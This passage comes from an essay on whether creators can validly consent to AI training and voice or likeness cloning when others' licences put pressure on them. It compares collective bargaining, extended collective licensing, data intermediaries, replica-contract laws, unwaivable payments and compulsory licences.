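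The ten-creator example has the same feature. The last creator gains 0.74 by sharing, yet she would be 4 better off if nobody had been able to share. She loses because the other nine also have the option, and she would gain 0.91 if she were the only one who had it. Velleman's patient, by contrast, may suffer even if she is the only one with the option, because other people will expect an explanation from her.

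Neither philosopher's argument shows that consent is invalid once somebody has the option. A dinner guest who would rather not have been invited can still validly accept. The arguments bear more directly on whether a company should make the offer, or whether a law should allow it.

### What makes this different from ordinary competition

The objection that a stricter test would invalidate too many agreements also applies here, because almost every business decision makes someone else's options worse. It is also not enough that the ten creators lose as a group. Members of a price-fixing cartel lose as a group when one of them breaks the agreement, and most people welcome this because customers pay less.

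One possible difference is that a licence lets a company build a competitor from the creators' own work. If nine novelists license their books, they help train a model that may write the kind of novel a tenth novelist writes. But the nine could also teach students who go on to compete with her, and she would have no complaint about that. A model can produce far more than any class of students, which makes her loss larger but doesn't show that the nine had no right to cause it.

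The genome case is different because Ruth's sister gives away part of what Ruth refused to give away. Ruth may lose her bookings to a speech model trained on nine other narrators, but the model doesn't contain her voice. The complaint that other people's consent has overridden one's own refusal is therefore stronger for correlated personal data than for most creative work. It would also be strong if colleagues' recordings let a developer imitate Ruth closely without using any of hers.

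It may also matter whether the buyer's business depends on the pressure on late signers. In the example with the £20,000 incomes, paying each actor what she earned before anyone signed would cost the agency £200,000, and the licences would bring in only £150,000. The agency makes money only because each signature lowers the price of the next. If the clones brought in £250,000, it could pay every actor her old income and still make £50,000. The pressure would then increase its profit, but the business would not depend on it.

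Many useful inventions would fail this test. Refrigerator makers could not have afforded to compensate everyone who sold ice, and clients who now get cheaper narration may be saving what the actors lose. But the agency needs the actors' permission, whereas refrigerator makers didn't need the ice sellers', and it gets that permission cheaply because the actors decide separately. Wertheimer would still ask which of Ruth's rights this violates. The most promising answer may be that the ten actors had a right to decide together whether the agency should build the catalogue.

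## The view that consent should be decided collectively

Ruth can sign the cloning licence or be one of the last actors on the roster without a clone. She can't secure a roster without clones on her own, because the other nine actors would also have to refuse. On this view, creators should therefore make such decisions as a group, through a union, a vote or an agent that bargains for all of them.

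A group can reach a different answer from its members because it compares everyone sharing their work with no one sharing it. In the ten-creator example, the platform could get the last creator to sign by offering just over 5.3 per cent of its AI revenue. Suppose instead that the creators decide as a group, and that sharing all their work would increase the audience from 100 to 150. The AI would attract half of that audience, leaving the creators with 75 plus their share of the AI's 75. They earned 100 before, so they would want at least a third of the AI revenue. If the audience didn't grow, they would want all of it, and the platform would have no reason to agree.

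A joint refusal also removes some of the pressure on each actor. If nobody on the roster has a clone, a client can't infer anything from Ruth's lack of one, and the agency can no longer treat her voice as surplus. Substitution is harder to prevent, because ten actors could all refuse and still lose their clients to another agency. The group therefore has to include most of the people who could replace its members.

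### Valid, or only better paid

Suppose the ten actors vote before anyone signs. Seven approve cloning at a minimum fee of £22,000 a year, though each actor may still refuse. Ruth votes against it but later signs because her live bookings are falling.

Wertheimer would say that Ruth's consent was valid without the vote, which only raised the fee for signing. Olsaretti would ask whether Ruth could live decently if she refused, and a higher fee doesn't help someone who doesn't sign. Guaranteeing live work to people who refuse would help her more, and the agency could do that without a vote.

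A defender of collective consent could argue instead that the ten actors hold a right together, and that the agency needs their joint permission as well as each individual's. Joint copyright sometimes works this way. In Britain, a company that wants to use a song by two writers needs permission from both, so one writer's consent can be valid but not enough. In the United States, either writer can grant a non-exclusive licence alone but must share the proceeds.

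A joint right is harder to justify for ten narrators than for the co-owners of a song, because each narrator owns a separate voice and competitors don't normally need each other's permission to make a deal. The case is stronger when a developer mixes all ten narrators' recordings into a general speech model, a single product that nobody can divide into ten parts, than when it creates a catalogue of separate replicas.

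After the vote, Ruth can no longer complain that the agency approached the actors in whatever order got the lowest price, or that she had no say in the terms. But her seven colleagues' clones put her under the same pressure as they would have without the vote. Joint decisions therefore seem mainly to improve the terms and the procedure. They make an individual's later consent more voluntary only if they also make refusing easier to bear.

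### Refusing if enough others refuse

Creators without a union can still coordinate through a conditional pledge, in which each promises to refuse only if enough others promise the same. Some crowdfunding sites use this principle, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

When the platform in the ten-creator example offers 8 per cent of its AI revenue, a creator earns more by refusing as long as no more than two others share. She can therefore safely promise to refuse on the condition that at least seven of the other nine make the same promise. If too few do, the pledge lapses and she may share her work, so she never has to refuse alone. If enough do and everyone who pledged keeps the promise, she earns more by refusing than by sharing. An organiser could also keep the names secret until the pledge reaches its target, so that the platform can't punish the first people to join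 or pay them to leave.

The platform could still pay three creators not to pledge, which would leave the other seven short of their target of eight. A target of five would be harder to block. It could leave five creators refusing while the other five share, but each refuser would then lose only about 0.08 of income by keeping her promise.

A pledge needs enforcement if the platform offers 20 per cent, because each creator then gains up to 0.91 by breaking it. If each creator paid a deposit of 1 and lost it by sharing, they would be better off keeping the pledge. Otherwise the pledge relies on loyalty or on fear of what colleagues will say, which is another kind of peer pressure.

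### Four designs

More permanent arrangements differ in who can say no and in what happens to people who disagree.

| Design | Who can say no | What happens to dissenters | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union minimum plus individual consent | The union can reject the terms, and each performer can reject a replica | Refusers may lose the job, and nobody may accept less than the minimum | SAG-AFTRA's film and television agreement, in use |
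| Group veto | The group | Members who want to license cannot | Proposals only |
| Collective licensing that owners join | Each owner, by not joining | Non-members keep their rights and get no fee | A British licence for text, which publishers began joining in 2026 |
| Extended collective licensing | Each owner, by opting out | The licence covers non-members who say nothing | A Danish licence for text, approved in December 2025 |

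A union minimum mostly restores bargaining power. In the example where each actor on Ruth's roster used to earn £20,000, the agency signed all ten for £110,000 and paid Ruth £4,000. The clones bring in £150,000, so with a minimum fee of £12,000 the agency would pay £140,000 in total and still make £10,000. With a minimum of £14,000, the fees would come to £152,000 and the agency would drop the plan, so a high enough minimum can work like a veto.

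A union minimum rate doesn't protect an actor who refuses to be cloned at any price, because clients can still replace her with a colleague's clone. Actors who never joined the union may benefit from the minimum without paying dues, which gives each actor a reason to let others pay for organising.

### A group that can refuse for everyone

Under a group veto, nobody may license unless the group agrees. A strike has a similar effect, but only until the union settles. Mandatory collective management is more lasting, because the law lets owners exercise a right only through a collective society. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a legal analysis of the options in Europe, notes that such a society can refuse to grant a licence. Under compulsory licences, by contrast, nobody can refuse. Scholars have suggested mandatory management for AI training, but it remains a proposal.

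A veto solves the problem of the joint choice most completely, but it also restricts members the most. An actor who is losing her voice to illness may badly want a clone of it, and her colleagues could vote to stop her. The group could exempt her or require more than a simple majority, but it would still be deciding what she may do with her own voice. It would also have to decide who gets a vote. Background actors outnumber stars and have different interests, and either group could outvote the other depending on how the rules weight their votes.

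A minimum fee also stops some willing people from making a deal, so this objection isn't decisive. But an actor who can't sell at £5,000 may be able to sell at £12,000, whereas a veto legally bars her from selling at any price.

### Licences that owners join

Collective licensing existed long before AI. Schools and businesses pay a society for permission to copy from many books and newspapers, and the society divides the money among the copyright owners. A society can license AI training in the same way for owners who authorise it.

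STIM, a Swedish music society, announced a collective AI licence for music in September 2025. In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency aimed to launch a training licence for text in the third quarter of that year. In March 2026 the scheme was still in its first stage, inviting publishers to opt in, according to Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme*.

The main argument for these schemes is that most creators can't negotiate with AI companies. Serena Dederding of the CLA told a UK Parliament committee that direct deals tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers. Kopiosto, a Finnish society, tells authors that individuals cannot make agreements with large technology companies about their work. Since 2025 authors have been able to authorise Kopiosto to act for them against unauthorised AI training. Both organisations would benefit from more collective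 licensing, but the pattern of deals supports their argument. Wolters Kluwer cites a British Film Institute count of more than 79 direct licensing agreements worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, and says direct licensing works only for companies with plenty of money.

But joining a society may not give small creators much power. Many of them don't know that a scheme exists or don't have time to join it, so the society's catalogue is incomplete. An AI company can go directly to a few large publishers instead, which leaves the society in much the same position as Ruth. Societies in the EU still rarely licensed work for AI training in 2025, according to an EU Council questionnaire.

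Owners who don't join a collective licence keep their right to refuse, but they get none of the money, and the members' licence may still help to build a system that competes with them. An opt-in licence therefore gets members a better price but leaves non-members as exposed as before to the effects of other owners' licensing. It doesn't let the group choose between everyone licensing and no one licensing.

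### Licences that cover people who say nothing

Under extended collective licensing, a society that represents many owners of a certain kind of work negotiates a licence, and the law extends it to non-members unless they opt out. The licence therefore covers the missing owners, since those who say nothing are included. The Nordic countries have used this method for decades.

Denmark approved its first extended collective licence for AI on 8 December 2025. *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining* (Foged, 2026) explains that the approval lets a society, Tekst & Node, license literary works for internal use in AI tools, for example in schools and companies. It doesn't cover training a commercial chatbot for the public.

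A Danish author who wants to keep her work out of AI training may have to object twice. EU law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the owner has reserved the right. An author who does not reserve the right is not paid for that use. If she reserves it, the extended licence may cover her work, and she is entitled to a share of the fees. To keep her work out altogether, she has to opt out of the extended licence as well.

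In December 2025, Norway's National Library made a deal with Kopinor, a society acting for 23 organisations of writers, artists, publishers and others. The deal covers the use of text from Norwegian newspapers to train general language models. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) sets the fee for 2026 at NOK 45 million. The agreement extends to copyright owners whom Kopinor doesn't represent only if a government office approves Kopinor for that purpose.

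Owners can exclude their work from future training before or after the agreement starts. But the library agreed assuming that the remaining texts would be representative in volume, language, genre and period. If enough owners withdraw, the library can end the agreement or ask for new terms, including a lower fee. Each owner therefore decides individually, but the agreement, much like a conditional pledge, depends on enough of them taking part.

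The agreement also limits competition with the newspapers, a limit no single journalist could have negotiated. The library may not train specialised models that deliver news services. Anyone may use the general models, but users may not build services whose main purpose is to replace access to the newspapers, unless they have a separate agreement with the owners (National Library of Norway, 2026). Publishers in the deal are exempt from one clause of the model licence, probably this one, but lose the exemption if they withdraw, so opting out can carry a disadvantage even when the right to do so was negotiated collectively.

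The library has since released models trained on the newspapers, Urke reported in August in *Norge betaler for språkmodeller trent på aviser* (2026). The newspapers' NOK 45 million was part of a September payout, according to Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere*. By October the project's future was in doubt, and Kopinor asked the culture minister in *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026) how the government could abruptly stop its most important AI project for the Norwegian language.

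In November 2024, Spain's government published a draft decree on extended collective licensing of works for generative AI, then withdrew it two months later after authors' organisations objected. The draft gave developers ten working days to stop using a work once its owner had opted out but, as Wolters Kluwer points out, didn't explain how they could do this for a model already on the market. A national licence also applies only in one country and can't override the EU's mining exception.

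Under an opt-out, the law authorises the use and gives authors a chance to stop it. An author's silence is poor evidence of consent, because she may never have heard of Tekst & Node, or may have meant to opt out and forgotten. This arrangement may be acceptable for a newspaper article, where the individual's stake is usually small and the alternative is often use without payment. But an opt-out protects people only if they know about it before the training starts.

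### Data as labour

Economists have proposed similar arrangements for people who aren't professional creators. Bergemann and colleagues credit Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and others (2018) with discussing how little people get for their personal data and what could balance the power of the companies that collect it. The 2018 proposal, "data as labor", treats data as work that deserves pay rather than as a free by-product of using an online service. People could form data unions to bargain over pay and withhold their data if a company refused.

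A data strike puts less immediate pressure on a company than a factory strike, which usually stops production. The company keeps the models it has already trained, and they become outdated only gradually. The union would be strongest where a company needs a steady supply of new material, such as news, and weakest where last year's recordings are good enough.

Membership is also harder to organise. Factory workers know who their colleagues are, but people whose data is interchangeable may be strangers in different countries. If a union of British narrators goes on strike, a developer may be able to train its model on recordings of British narrators outside the union.

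### Why property rights may not be enough

A data intermediary is an organisation that bargains on behalf of many people over the use of their data. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) argues that creators need one even if the law gives each of them a firm right to refuse. In the paper's model, creators with full rights still receive too little because they sell to a single powerful buyer.

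Each creator *i* supplies content that helps an AI firm to find X, the best answer to a user's question. Her content is an imperfect guide to X:

s_i = X + ε_i + β_i η.

ε_i is her own error, which shrinks as she puts in more effort. The second error, η, comes from a trend or bias that many creators share, and β_i measures how closely she follows it. A highly original creator has a β_i near zero. The AI firm combines everyone's content and earns more when it can estimate X more precisely. It offers each creator a price per unit of effort, and she decides how much effort to put in.

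In an illustrative case, each unit of a highly original creator's effort is worth £100 to the firm, and her cost is £50 multiplied by the square of the number of units she supplies. Their combined gain is greatest at one unit, which is worth £100 and costs her £50. But the firm makes the most money by offering £50 per unit, at which she supplies only half a unit. To get 0.6 units, it would have to offer £60 for every unit, raising its total payment from £25 to £36, an increase of £11 for extra effort worth only £10.

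| Arrangement | Effort | Payment to creator | Creator's gain after costs | AI firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm sets the price | 0.5 | £25.00 | £12.50 | £25.00 |
| Intermediary charges £100 per unit | 1 | £100.00 | £50.00 | £0 |
| Intermediary charges £100 per unit, less a fixed £31.25 | 1 | £68.75 | £18.75 | £31.25 |

The intermediary sets the price per unit high enough to get the best amount of effort from the creator. In this example, that price alone would leave the firm with nothing, so it would walk away. A fixed payment solves this by dividing the gains without affecting the creator's effort. If both sides have equal bargaining power and could otherwise return to the first arrangement, as the table assumes, they split the extra £12.50 and both do better than before. Economists call this combination a two-part tariff. Dai and colleagues prove that it restores the efficient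 outcome for any number of creators, provided there is some surplus to share.

Their most surprising result is that the firm's pricing pushes effort furthest below the efficient level among the most original creators. These creators' effort falls to about half of that level, while in a very large market of equally conventional creators, effort falls only to about 79 per cent of it. If many people report the same news, the first report is valuable and the rest add little, so each of them would put in little effort even in an ideal market, and the firm has little left to cut. The result does not mean that the firm pays original creators a lower price per unit.

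In the 2022 model by Acemoglu and colleagues, data is cheap because people's information overlaps. In Dai and colleagues' model, the buyer's power causes the shortfall in payment, and the overlap determines who bears it.

They also describe a longer-term problem. As AI improves, conventional creators rely on it more and their work becomes more alike. The price of content stays low, original creators leave, and the AI's precision reaches a limit that more conventional content cannot raise. This outcome depends on the firm paying everyone the same price. If it could recognise original work and pay more for it, those creators would have less reason to leave.

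### What the intermediary has to know

Dai and colleagues assume that the intermediary knows how original each creator is, what her effort costs, and what she could earn elsewhere. They also assume it serves the creators faithfully. They call the result a benchmark rather than a finished policy, because real intermediaries will know less and serve creators less faithfully.

Paying by contribution is hard even for an honest intermediary. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose dividing royalties by the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each owner adds across every order in which the owners could have joined. Suppose a model earns £10 with either of two similar narrators and £12 with both. The second to sign adds only £2, which is roughly how the agency values Ruth. The Shapley value averages £10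 and £2, giving each narrator £6 regardless of who signs first.

In tests with paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, the method gave the largest share to the artist whose style an image most resembled. But exact calculation requires training a model on every combination of owners, 1,024 for ten owners and more than a million for twenty. Approximations require less computation. Wang and colleagues expect the method to work best with a handful of owners, since a very small owner's share would be tiny and unreliable. They also assume that nobody pads a collection with other people's work to get a larger share.

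An intermediary may also have its own reasons to make deals, since a society that keeps part of each fee earns nothing when its members refuse. Viveca Still (2026), in *Licensing works for AI*, asks whether Nordic societies comply with EU law when their licences include uses that copyright exceptions already allow for free. Clients would be paying for permission they don't need for those uses. Members can also disagree. Kopinor acts for both journalists and newspaper publishers, who may want different shares of the same fee. Members can limit these problems by electing the managers, inspecting the accounts and keeping the right to leave, but if too many leave, the intermediary loses the bargaining power that made it useful.

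The model also assumes that the intermediary has some bargaining power without explaining where it comes from. If the intermediary had none, the creators would receive only what they could have earned elsewhere. The model leaves out the harm that worries Ruth most, which is that the AI's output could take work away from the people who trained it. It represents people who object to AI on principle only as people who can earn more elsewhere. It supports the claim that bargaining together can improve creators' pay and incentives, but it doesn't bear on whether their consent is valid.

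### When bargaining together is illegal

Competition law normally forbids businesses from agreeing on prices or jointly refusing to deal with a customer. Self-employed creators count as businesses under it, so a conditional pledge could be illegal even if every member joined freely.

American antitrust law exempts unions that bargain over their members' labour, but the exemption usually covers only employees. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against self-employed lawyers in Washington who had stopped accepting court appointments to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Many people thought the lawyers' pay was too low, but the court still treated the boycott as illegal price-fixing. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of jockeys who had gone on strike in Puerto Rico, holding that independent contractors can qualify for the exemption if the dispute is about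 pay for their work. It distinguished the jockeys from fishermen in a 1942 case, who had been selling fish rather than labour.

Ruth is like the jockeys when she reads a script in a studio. When she licenses existing recordings, she is more like the fishermen, as is a novelist who licenses a finished book. Antitrust law gives collective societies a little more latitude. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that a blanket licence for music was not automatically illegal, partly because the composers could still license their songs individually. A group veto would remove that freedom. Dai and colleagues think their intermediary would probably need an exemption from Congress. A 2023 bill, the Protect Working Musicians Act, would have let small music creators bargain collectively with streaming platforms and AI developers.

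EU law gives self-employed people more protection when they bargain collectively. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that a Dutch union's agreement on minimum fees for substitute orchestra musicians was exempt from competition law only if the musicians were really in the same position as employees. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines widened the protection for people who work alone. They treat someone who gets at least half of her work income from one client as comparable to an employee. The Commission also said it would not act against collective agreements on working conditions with much stronger companies, such as those with at least ten staff or an annual turnover above €2 million. The same applies to collective agreements that authors and performers make under the 2019 copyright directive.

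The guidelines cover people who mainly sell their own work and exclude those who merely exploit an asset, such as a flat they rent out. A performer who grants a cloning licence doesn't clearly belong to either group, because her labour made the recordings but she may do nothing while her replica earns money. National courts may also take a different view, since the guidelines bind only the Commission.

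European policy is still changing. In March 2026, the European Parliament asked the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences for each sector where appropriate. That September, the Commission opened a consultation on copyright, including its use in AI (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026).

### Whether a group can consent to the use of a face

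A collecting society may be acting reasonably when it licenses newspaper articles for authors who have said nothing, but it is much harder to accept that a union could let a studio put a member's face in a film when she has said nothing. The studio owes her a duty not to use her face without consent, so other people can't normally waive that duty unless she has authorised them.

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethics for medical research, allows researchers to consult community leaders but not to enrol a competent adult who hasn't freely agreed. European privacy law doesn't treat silence as consent, so it would be difficult to rely on an extended licence for personal data such as a voice or face if consent were the legal basis.

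A performer can still appoint an agent. Ruth could authorise her union to license her voice for safety videos at an agreed fee, and the agency could rely on the union's consent because that consent would ultimately be hers. She would need to know what she was authorising and be able to withdraw the authority. A general promise to accept whatever the majority decides would be a much weaker basis for using her voice in a political advertisement.

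Unlike approval on a member's behalf, a group's refusal waives nobody's rights. It limits what members may sell, and they may have good reasons to resent it, but it doesn't allow anyone's likeness to be used without that person's consent. A group can therefore have the authority to block a replica or set conditions for it without having the authority to approve one over the performer's objection.

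Training a general speech model falls somewhere between the cases of the newspaper archive and the face. If a developer mixes Ruth's recordings with those of thousands of other people and nobody can recognise her in the result, a collective licence with an easy opt-out is easier to defend, though it would have to forbid replicas.

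## The view that some terms should not depend on consent

A group that bargains well can raise the price of a licence, but its members may still sign because they would lose their work if they refused. If pressure makes consent a poor safeguard, the law could set some of the licence's terms regardless of what a creator signs. Employment law already does this, since a worker can't validly agree to earn less than the minimum wage, however much she wants the job.

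Under such a law, a court checks whether Ruth's contract contains a term the law forbids or lacks one it requires, and doesn't have to decide whether she signed voluntarily.

### Don't ask, don't tell, don't use

Peppet, who expects disclosure by some people to force disclosure by others, compares three kinds of rule that might stop this.

A "don't ask" rule forbids requests for certain information. American employers, for example, may not ask job applicants about disabilities. Peppet thinks these rules rarely work alone, because applicants volunteer information that helps them, as one classmate did when she told every employer that she did not want children in the next five years.

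A don't-ask rule for body scans would stop casting directors from asking whether an actor will accept a replica, but actors who wanted the work would state on their CVs that they accept one. A rule against asking for training licences might work better, since a novelist gains little by volunteering one unless her publisher takes a share of the fee.

A "don't tell" rule also stops people from disclosing information they want to share. American banks may not publicise the results of official inspections, because customers would rush from the weaker banks to those that published good reports. Peppet doubts that governments could treat individuals this way. He argues that forbidding people to describe themselves on a CV would be bizarre and, in the United States, unconstitutional. People also find other ways to signal what they may not say. Under such a rule, actors in Ruth's trade could not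 tell clients that they had clones, but an agency could promise revisions within ten minutes, and clients would understand that clones were available.

A "don't use" rule forbids someone to act on information, however they got it. American lenders may not refuse credit because of a bankruptcy more than ten years old, and a 2008 law bars health insurers from using genetic information. Peppet considers such rules the best defence against unraveling, since people gain nothing by disclosing favourable information if nobody may reward them for it. But Congress took more than a decade to pass the genetics law, and many people doubt that regulators can fully enforce it.

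A don't-use rule for scans would bar producers from rejecting an actor for live work because she had refused a replica. It would help the twelve actors in the earlier example whom producers wrongly suspected of being difficult. A breach would be hard to prove, because producers seldom have to explain why somebody else got the part. The rule also wouldn't stop producers from using clones in place of live actors, so protecting Ruth's live work would require restricting the clones themselves. Likewise, a law could stop publishers from rejecting novelists for refusing training licences, but developers could still train on other people's novels.

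Peppet expects both companies and people who profit by disclosing to oppose don't-use rules. In the earlier example of five workers, workers 3, 4 and 5 disclosed when disclosing cost each worker 0.75. A don't-use rule would pay all five the average wage of 3. Workers 1 and 2 would each gain 1.5 and worker 3 would gain 0.75, while worker 4 would lose 0.25 and worker 5 would lose 1.25. The group would gain 2.25 overall because three workers would avoid the cost of disclosing, but the two best workers would still have reason to oppose the rule.

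He is more hopeful where people can easily picture the threat. California, New York and Connecticut restricted car rental companies' use of tracking devices soon after the first complaints. Other states stopped employers from requiring implanted identity tags before employers could try them.

### Clauses that courts won't enforce

Legislatures can also tell courts not to enforce certain agreements. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024), an analysis of the state's bill on digital replicas, lists two older examples. A worker's promise to an employer not to join a union is unenforceable in California. An employer can't make a Californian worker take a local dispute to another state's courts, unless the worker had a lawyer when she agreed to do so.

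The rule about unions fixes an outcome, unlike the rule about courts, which only requires a better procedure. California law also fixes an outcome by limiting personal service contracts to seven years, whatever the parties sign. In 1944 a court applied that limit to free the actor Olivia de Havilland from her contract with Warner Bros. The limit covers a person's services, so it might not restrict how long a studio can use a replica.

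AB 2602, which became law in September 2024, mostly improves the procedure. Its enacted text, California's *Labor Code section 927*, makes a replica clause unenforceable only if the clause meets all three of the following conditions.

First, the clause must allow a replica to do work the person would otherwise have done in person. This condition might not cover a replica that performs a stunt no human could survive.

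Second, the clause must lack a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. "Radio advertisements for one brand of tractor until December" would probably be specific enough, while "any purpose in any medium" would not. Even without such a description, the clause still holds for uses consistent with both the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording. A studio might therefore be able to correct a misread line in the film an actor was hired for, but not put her in a different film.

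Third, the person must have lacked suitable representation. A lawyer counts if the lawyer negotiated the replica licence and the person signed or initialled clearly stated commercial terms. A union counts if it represents workers who do that kind of job and its collective agreement expressly addresses replicas.

Because all three conditions must hold, either a specific description or suitable representation saves the clause:

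| Specific description of uses? | Suitable lawyer or union? | Can the company enforce the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Only for uses that fit the original job |

Assembly member Kalra, the bill's author, told the committee that it would require both informed consent and proper representation, but the text requires only one of the two. A studio can bind a newcomer who has no lawyer if it describes the uses well, or a union member with a vague clause if the union's agreement addresses replicas. The law sets no minimum for the protection that agreement must give.

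The law also does not affect the rest of the contract, including any promise of exclusivity. An actor could successfully challenge the clause about her replica and still be unable to license her voice to anyone else.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2602* (2024), as introduced that February, went further than the enacted law. It also covered clauses that let a company train generative AI on someone's voice and likeness, applied to existing contracts, and required companies to notify people whose clauses had become unenforceable. The final version covers only new performances by replicas from January 2025 and doesn't mention training. SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill, the recording industry's trade association supported it, and the committee received no opposition in time for its July hearing. Companies may have had little reason to object, since they could comply by describing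 a job properly.

New York has a similar law with the same three conditions, which declares such clauses "contrary to public policy" and void (New York State Senate, *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas*, 2025). New York's law covers only copies that an ordinary person could not readily distinguish from the real voice or likeness. California's law covers highly realistic copies that are readily identifiable as the person, so it might cover a clone that listeners recognise as Ruth but can also tell is artificial.

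Under a literal reading of New York's oddly worded text on lawyers, an actor without a lawyer meets that part of the third condition only if the contract also fails to state the licensing terms clearly. Clear terms in a separately signed document might then keep a provision with a vague description of uses enforceable, even if no lawyer had seen it. A court could instead read the law like California's, which requires both a lawyer and clear terms.

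### What a good lawyer can't change

If the studio describes the replica's uses precisely, neither law helps the background actor whose rent is due on Friday. Even if a union representative explained every line to her, she could still sign because the studio will not otherwise let her work. Olsaretti would call that choice non-voluntary, but courts in both states could enforce the clause.

Ruth gets no help either. Her licence has clear terms, so it probably doesn't meet the second condition, whether or not she has a lawyer. A lawyer might persuade the agency to exclude political advertisements or shorten the term, but the agency already has eight other voices and still wouldn't need hers.

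These laws mainly fix the information problem, and they are well suited to it. The Senate committee worried about actors who sign away replica rights "without fully appreciating the terms or consequences". To address competitive pressure as well, a law would have to protect people who refuse to sign or guarantee something to those who do.

### Payments nobody can sign away

EU law guarantees some payments to authors and performers even after they have sold their rights. Since 1992, performers who transfer their rental rights in a film or sound recording to its producer have kept a right to "equitable remuneration" from rentals. They can't waive this right, and a collecting society may claim the money for them.

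A 2011 directive, which extended the protection of sound recordings from 50 to 70 years, did something similar for session musicians who had sold their rights for a single fee. Record producers must set aside 20 per cent of their revenue from sales and streaming in the extra years for these musicians, who can't waive their share.

The 2019 copyright directive lets authors and performers claim more money if their original pay turns out to be disproportionately low compared with later revenue. A contract can't exclude this right, although a collective agreement can replace it with a comparable one. But an actor who depends on a studio for her next job may not dare to make a claim. A payment that a society collects automatically avoids that problem.

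A payment has to be unwaivable to survive competition. Suppose a law gave every cloned actor half of what her clone earned but let her give it up. The agency could put a waiver in its standard form, and an actor who refused to sign it would cost more than colleagues who did. Actors would therefore have a reason to waive the payment to get work, and soon hardly anybody would receive it. If the law didn't allow waivers, no actor could undercut the others by giving up her share.

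The roster whose members each used to earn £20,000 shows how much this could help. The agency paid the first actor £20,000 a year, the ninth £4,000 and the tenth £2,000. If the ten clones bring in £15,000 each and the law reserves half of that for the actor, each actor must get at least £7,500. The last three actors gain £10,500 between them, and the agency's profit falls from £40,000 to £29,500.

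The first seven gain nothing, because the agency can cut their ordinary fees by the amount of the guaranteed payment. If the law reserved only a fifth, or £3,000, Ruth would gain nothing either, since the agency could pay her £3,000 under the law and £1,000 on top. The law would also have to stop the agency from recovering the money through charges for "studio time" or "hosting".

An unwaivable payment resembles a union minimum, except that it also protects people outside the union and rises with the clone's earnings. Neither helps people who refuse. The payment suits replicas better than general models, because an agency knows how much Ruth's clone earned last month, while it is hard to tell how much of a chatbot's revenue came from one novel.

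### Paid, but unable to refuse

A compulsory licence lets people use a work without the owner's consent, but requires them to pay. The United States has had one for songs since 1909. Once a songwriter has allowed a recording of a song, other musicians may release their own versions without asking, as long as they pay the official rate.

An Indian government committee proposes the same approach for AI training in *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper from the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade. Under a single licence and payment for the whole country, developers could train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully. Unlike under extended collective licensing, owners could not opt out.

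According to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* (2025), a majority of the eight-member committee supported the plan after rejecting the main alternatives. Technology companies mostly wanted an exception that would let them train for free, which the committee thought would leave creators "powerless to seek compensation". It considered individual licences unworkable because there are too many owners. It also rejected opt-outs, since small creators often don't know about them, lack bargaining power and can't detect unauthorised copying.

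One non-profit body would collect the royalties and pass them to owners through copyright societies. Owners who are not members could claim a share by registering their works. Developers would have to summarise the kinds and sources of data they used so that the body could divide the money among books, music and other classes of work. Developers would also owe royalties on systems already earning money. Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026) reported that a government-appointed committee would set the rates and that courts could review them.

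The plan reversed the government's earlier position. According to SpicyIP's legal critique *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026), the commerce ministry said in February 2024 that developers would need owners' permission for commercial uses not covered by fair dealing, India's exception for certain unlicensed uses.

It has not become law. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to temporarily halt OpenAI's alleged use of articles from the news agency ANI. The legal journalist Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the judge provisionally found the training to be fair dealing and thought requiring licences from many sources would make language models uneconomic. In October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the Indian government's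 committee on AI and copyright had gone quiet and still had not published its second paper, on copyright in AI-generated works, which it had promised by February.

The court's ruling changes what owners would lose under the proposal. If they have a right to refuse training, a compulsory licence replaces that right with payment. If training is already lawful without permission, they have no such right to lose, and the licence gives them money they would not otherwise get.

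A compulsory licence removes the pressure from other people's agreements because it doesn't require anyone to agree. A developer can't sign the cheapest authors first or tell the last one that it no longer needs her. Wertheimer's and Olsaretti's questions about consent no longer arise. The licence needs a different justification, as a tax does, and much depends on the rate. In the ten-creator example, a compulsory licence paying 20 per cent of AI revenue would leave each creator with 6 instead of 10, the same as the market outcome at that rate. At 60 per cent, each would have 8.

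The payment may also not reach the people who did the work. Open Future, a policy organisation that welcomed the shift from permission to payment, objects in *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) that only rights holders would receive money. If a narrator has sold the rights in her recordings, the royalties could go to an audiobook company instead.

### People who don't want the money

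A royalty does little for a novelist who thinks that machines shouldn't write novels. Under the Indian plan, she could put her work behind a paywall that developers could not lawfully bypass, but a developer that lawfully bought access could still train on it. *AI and copyright*, an opinion piece in Deccan Herald, objects that no Indian owner could withhold work and recommends an opt-out combined with commercial licences.

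Supporters can reply, as the committee did, that opt-outs protect few people in practice. They can add that the novelist would have to compete with the model even if she refused. Those are good arguments about her income but weaker ones about her conscience, because she may still object to contributing to the model, much as a pacifist whose taxes buy weapons may still object to being made to build them.

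This objection is much stronger for likenesses. A compulsory licence for replicas would let any studio put Ruth's voice in any film for the official fee, which would take away the right that makes her consent matter. Even a licence limited to training would need to exclude models that can imitate her. For people who object to being copied, a don't-use rule is more useful than a guaranteed payment, because it protects them when they say no.

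### The charge of paternalism

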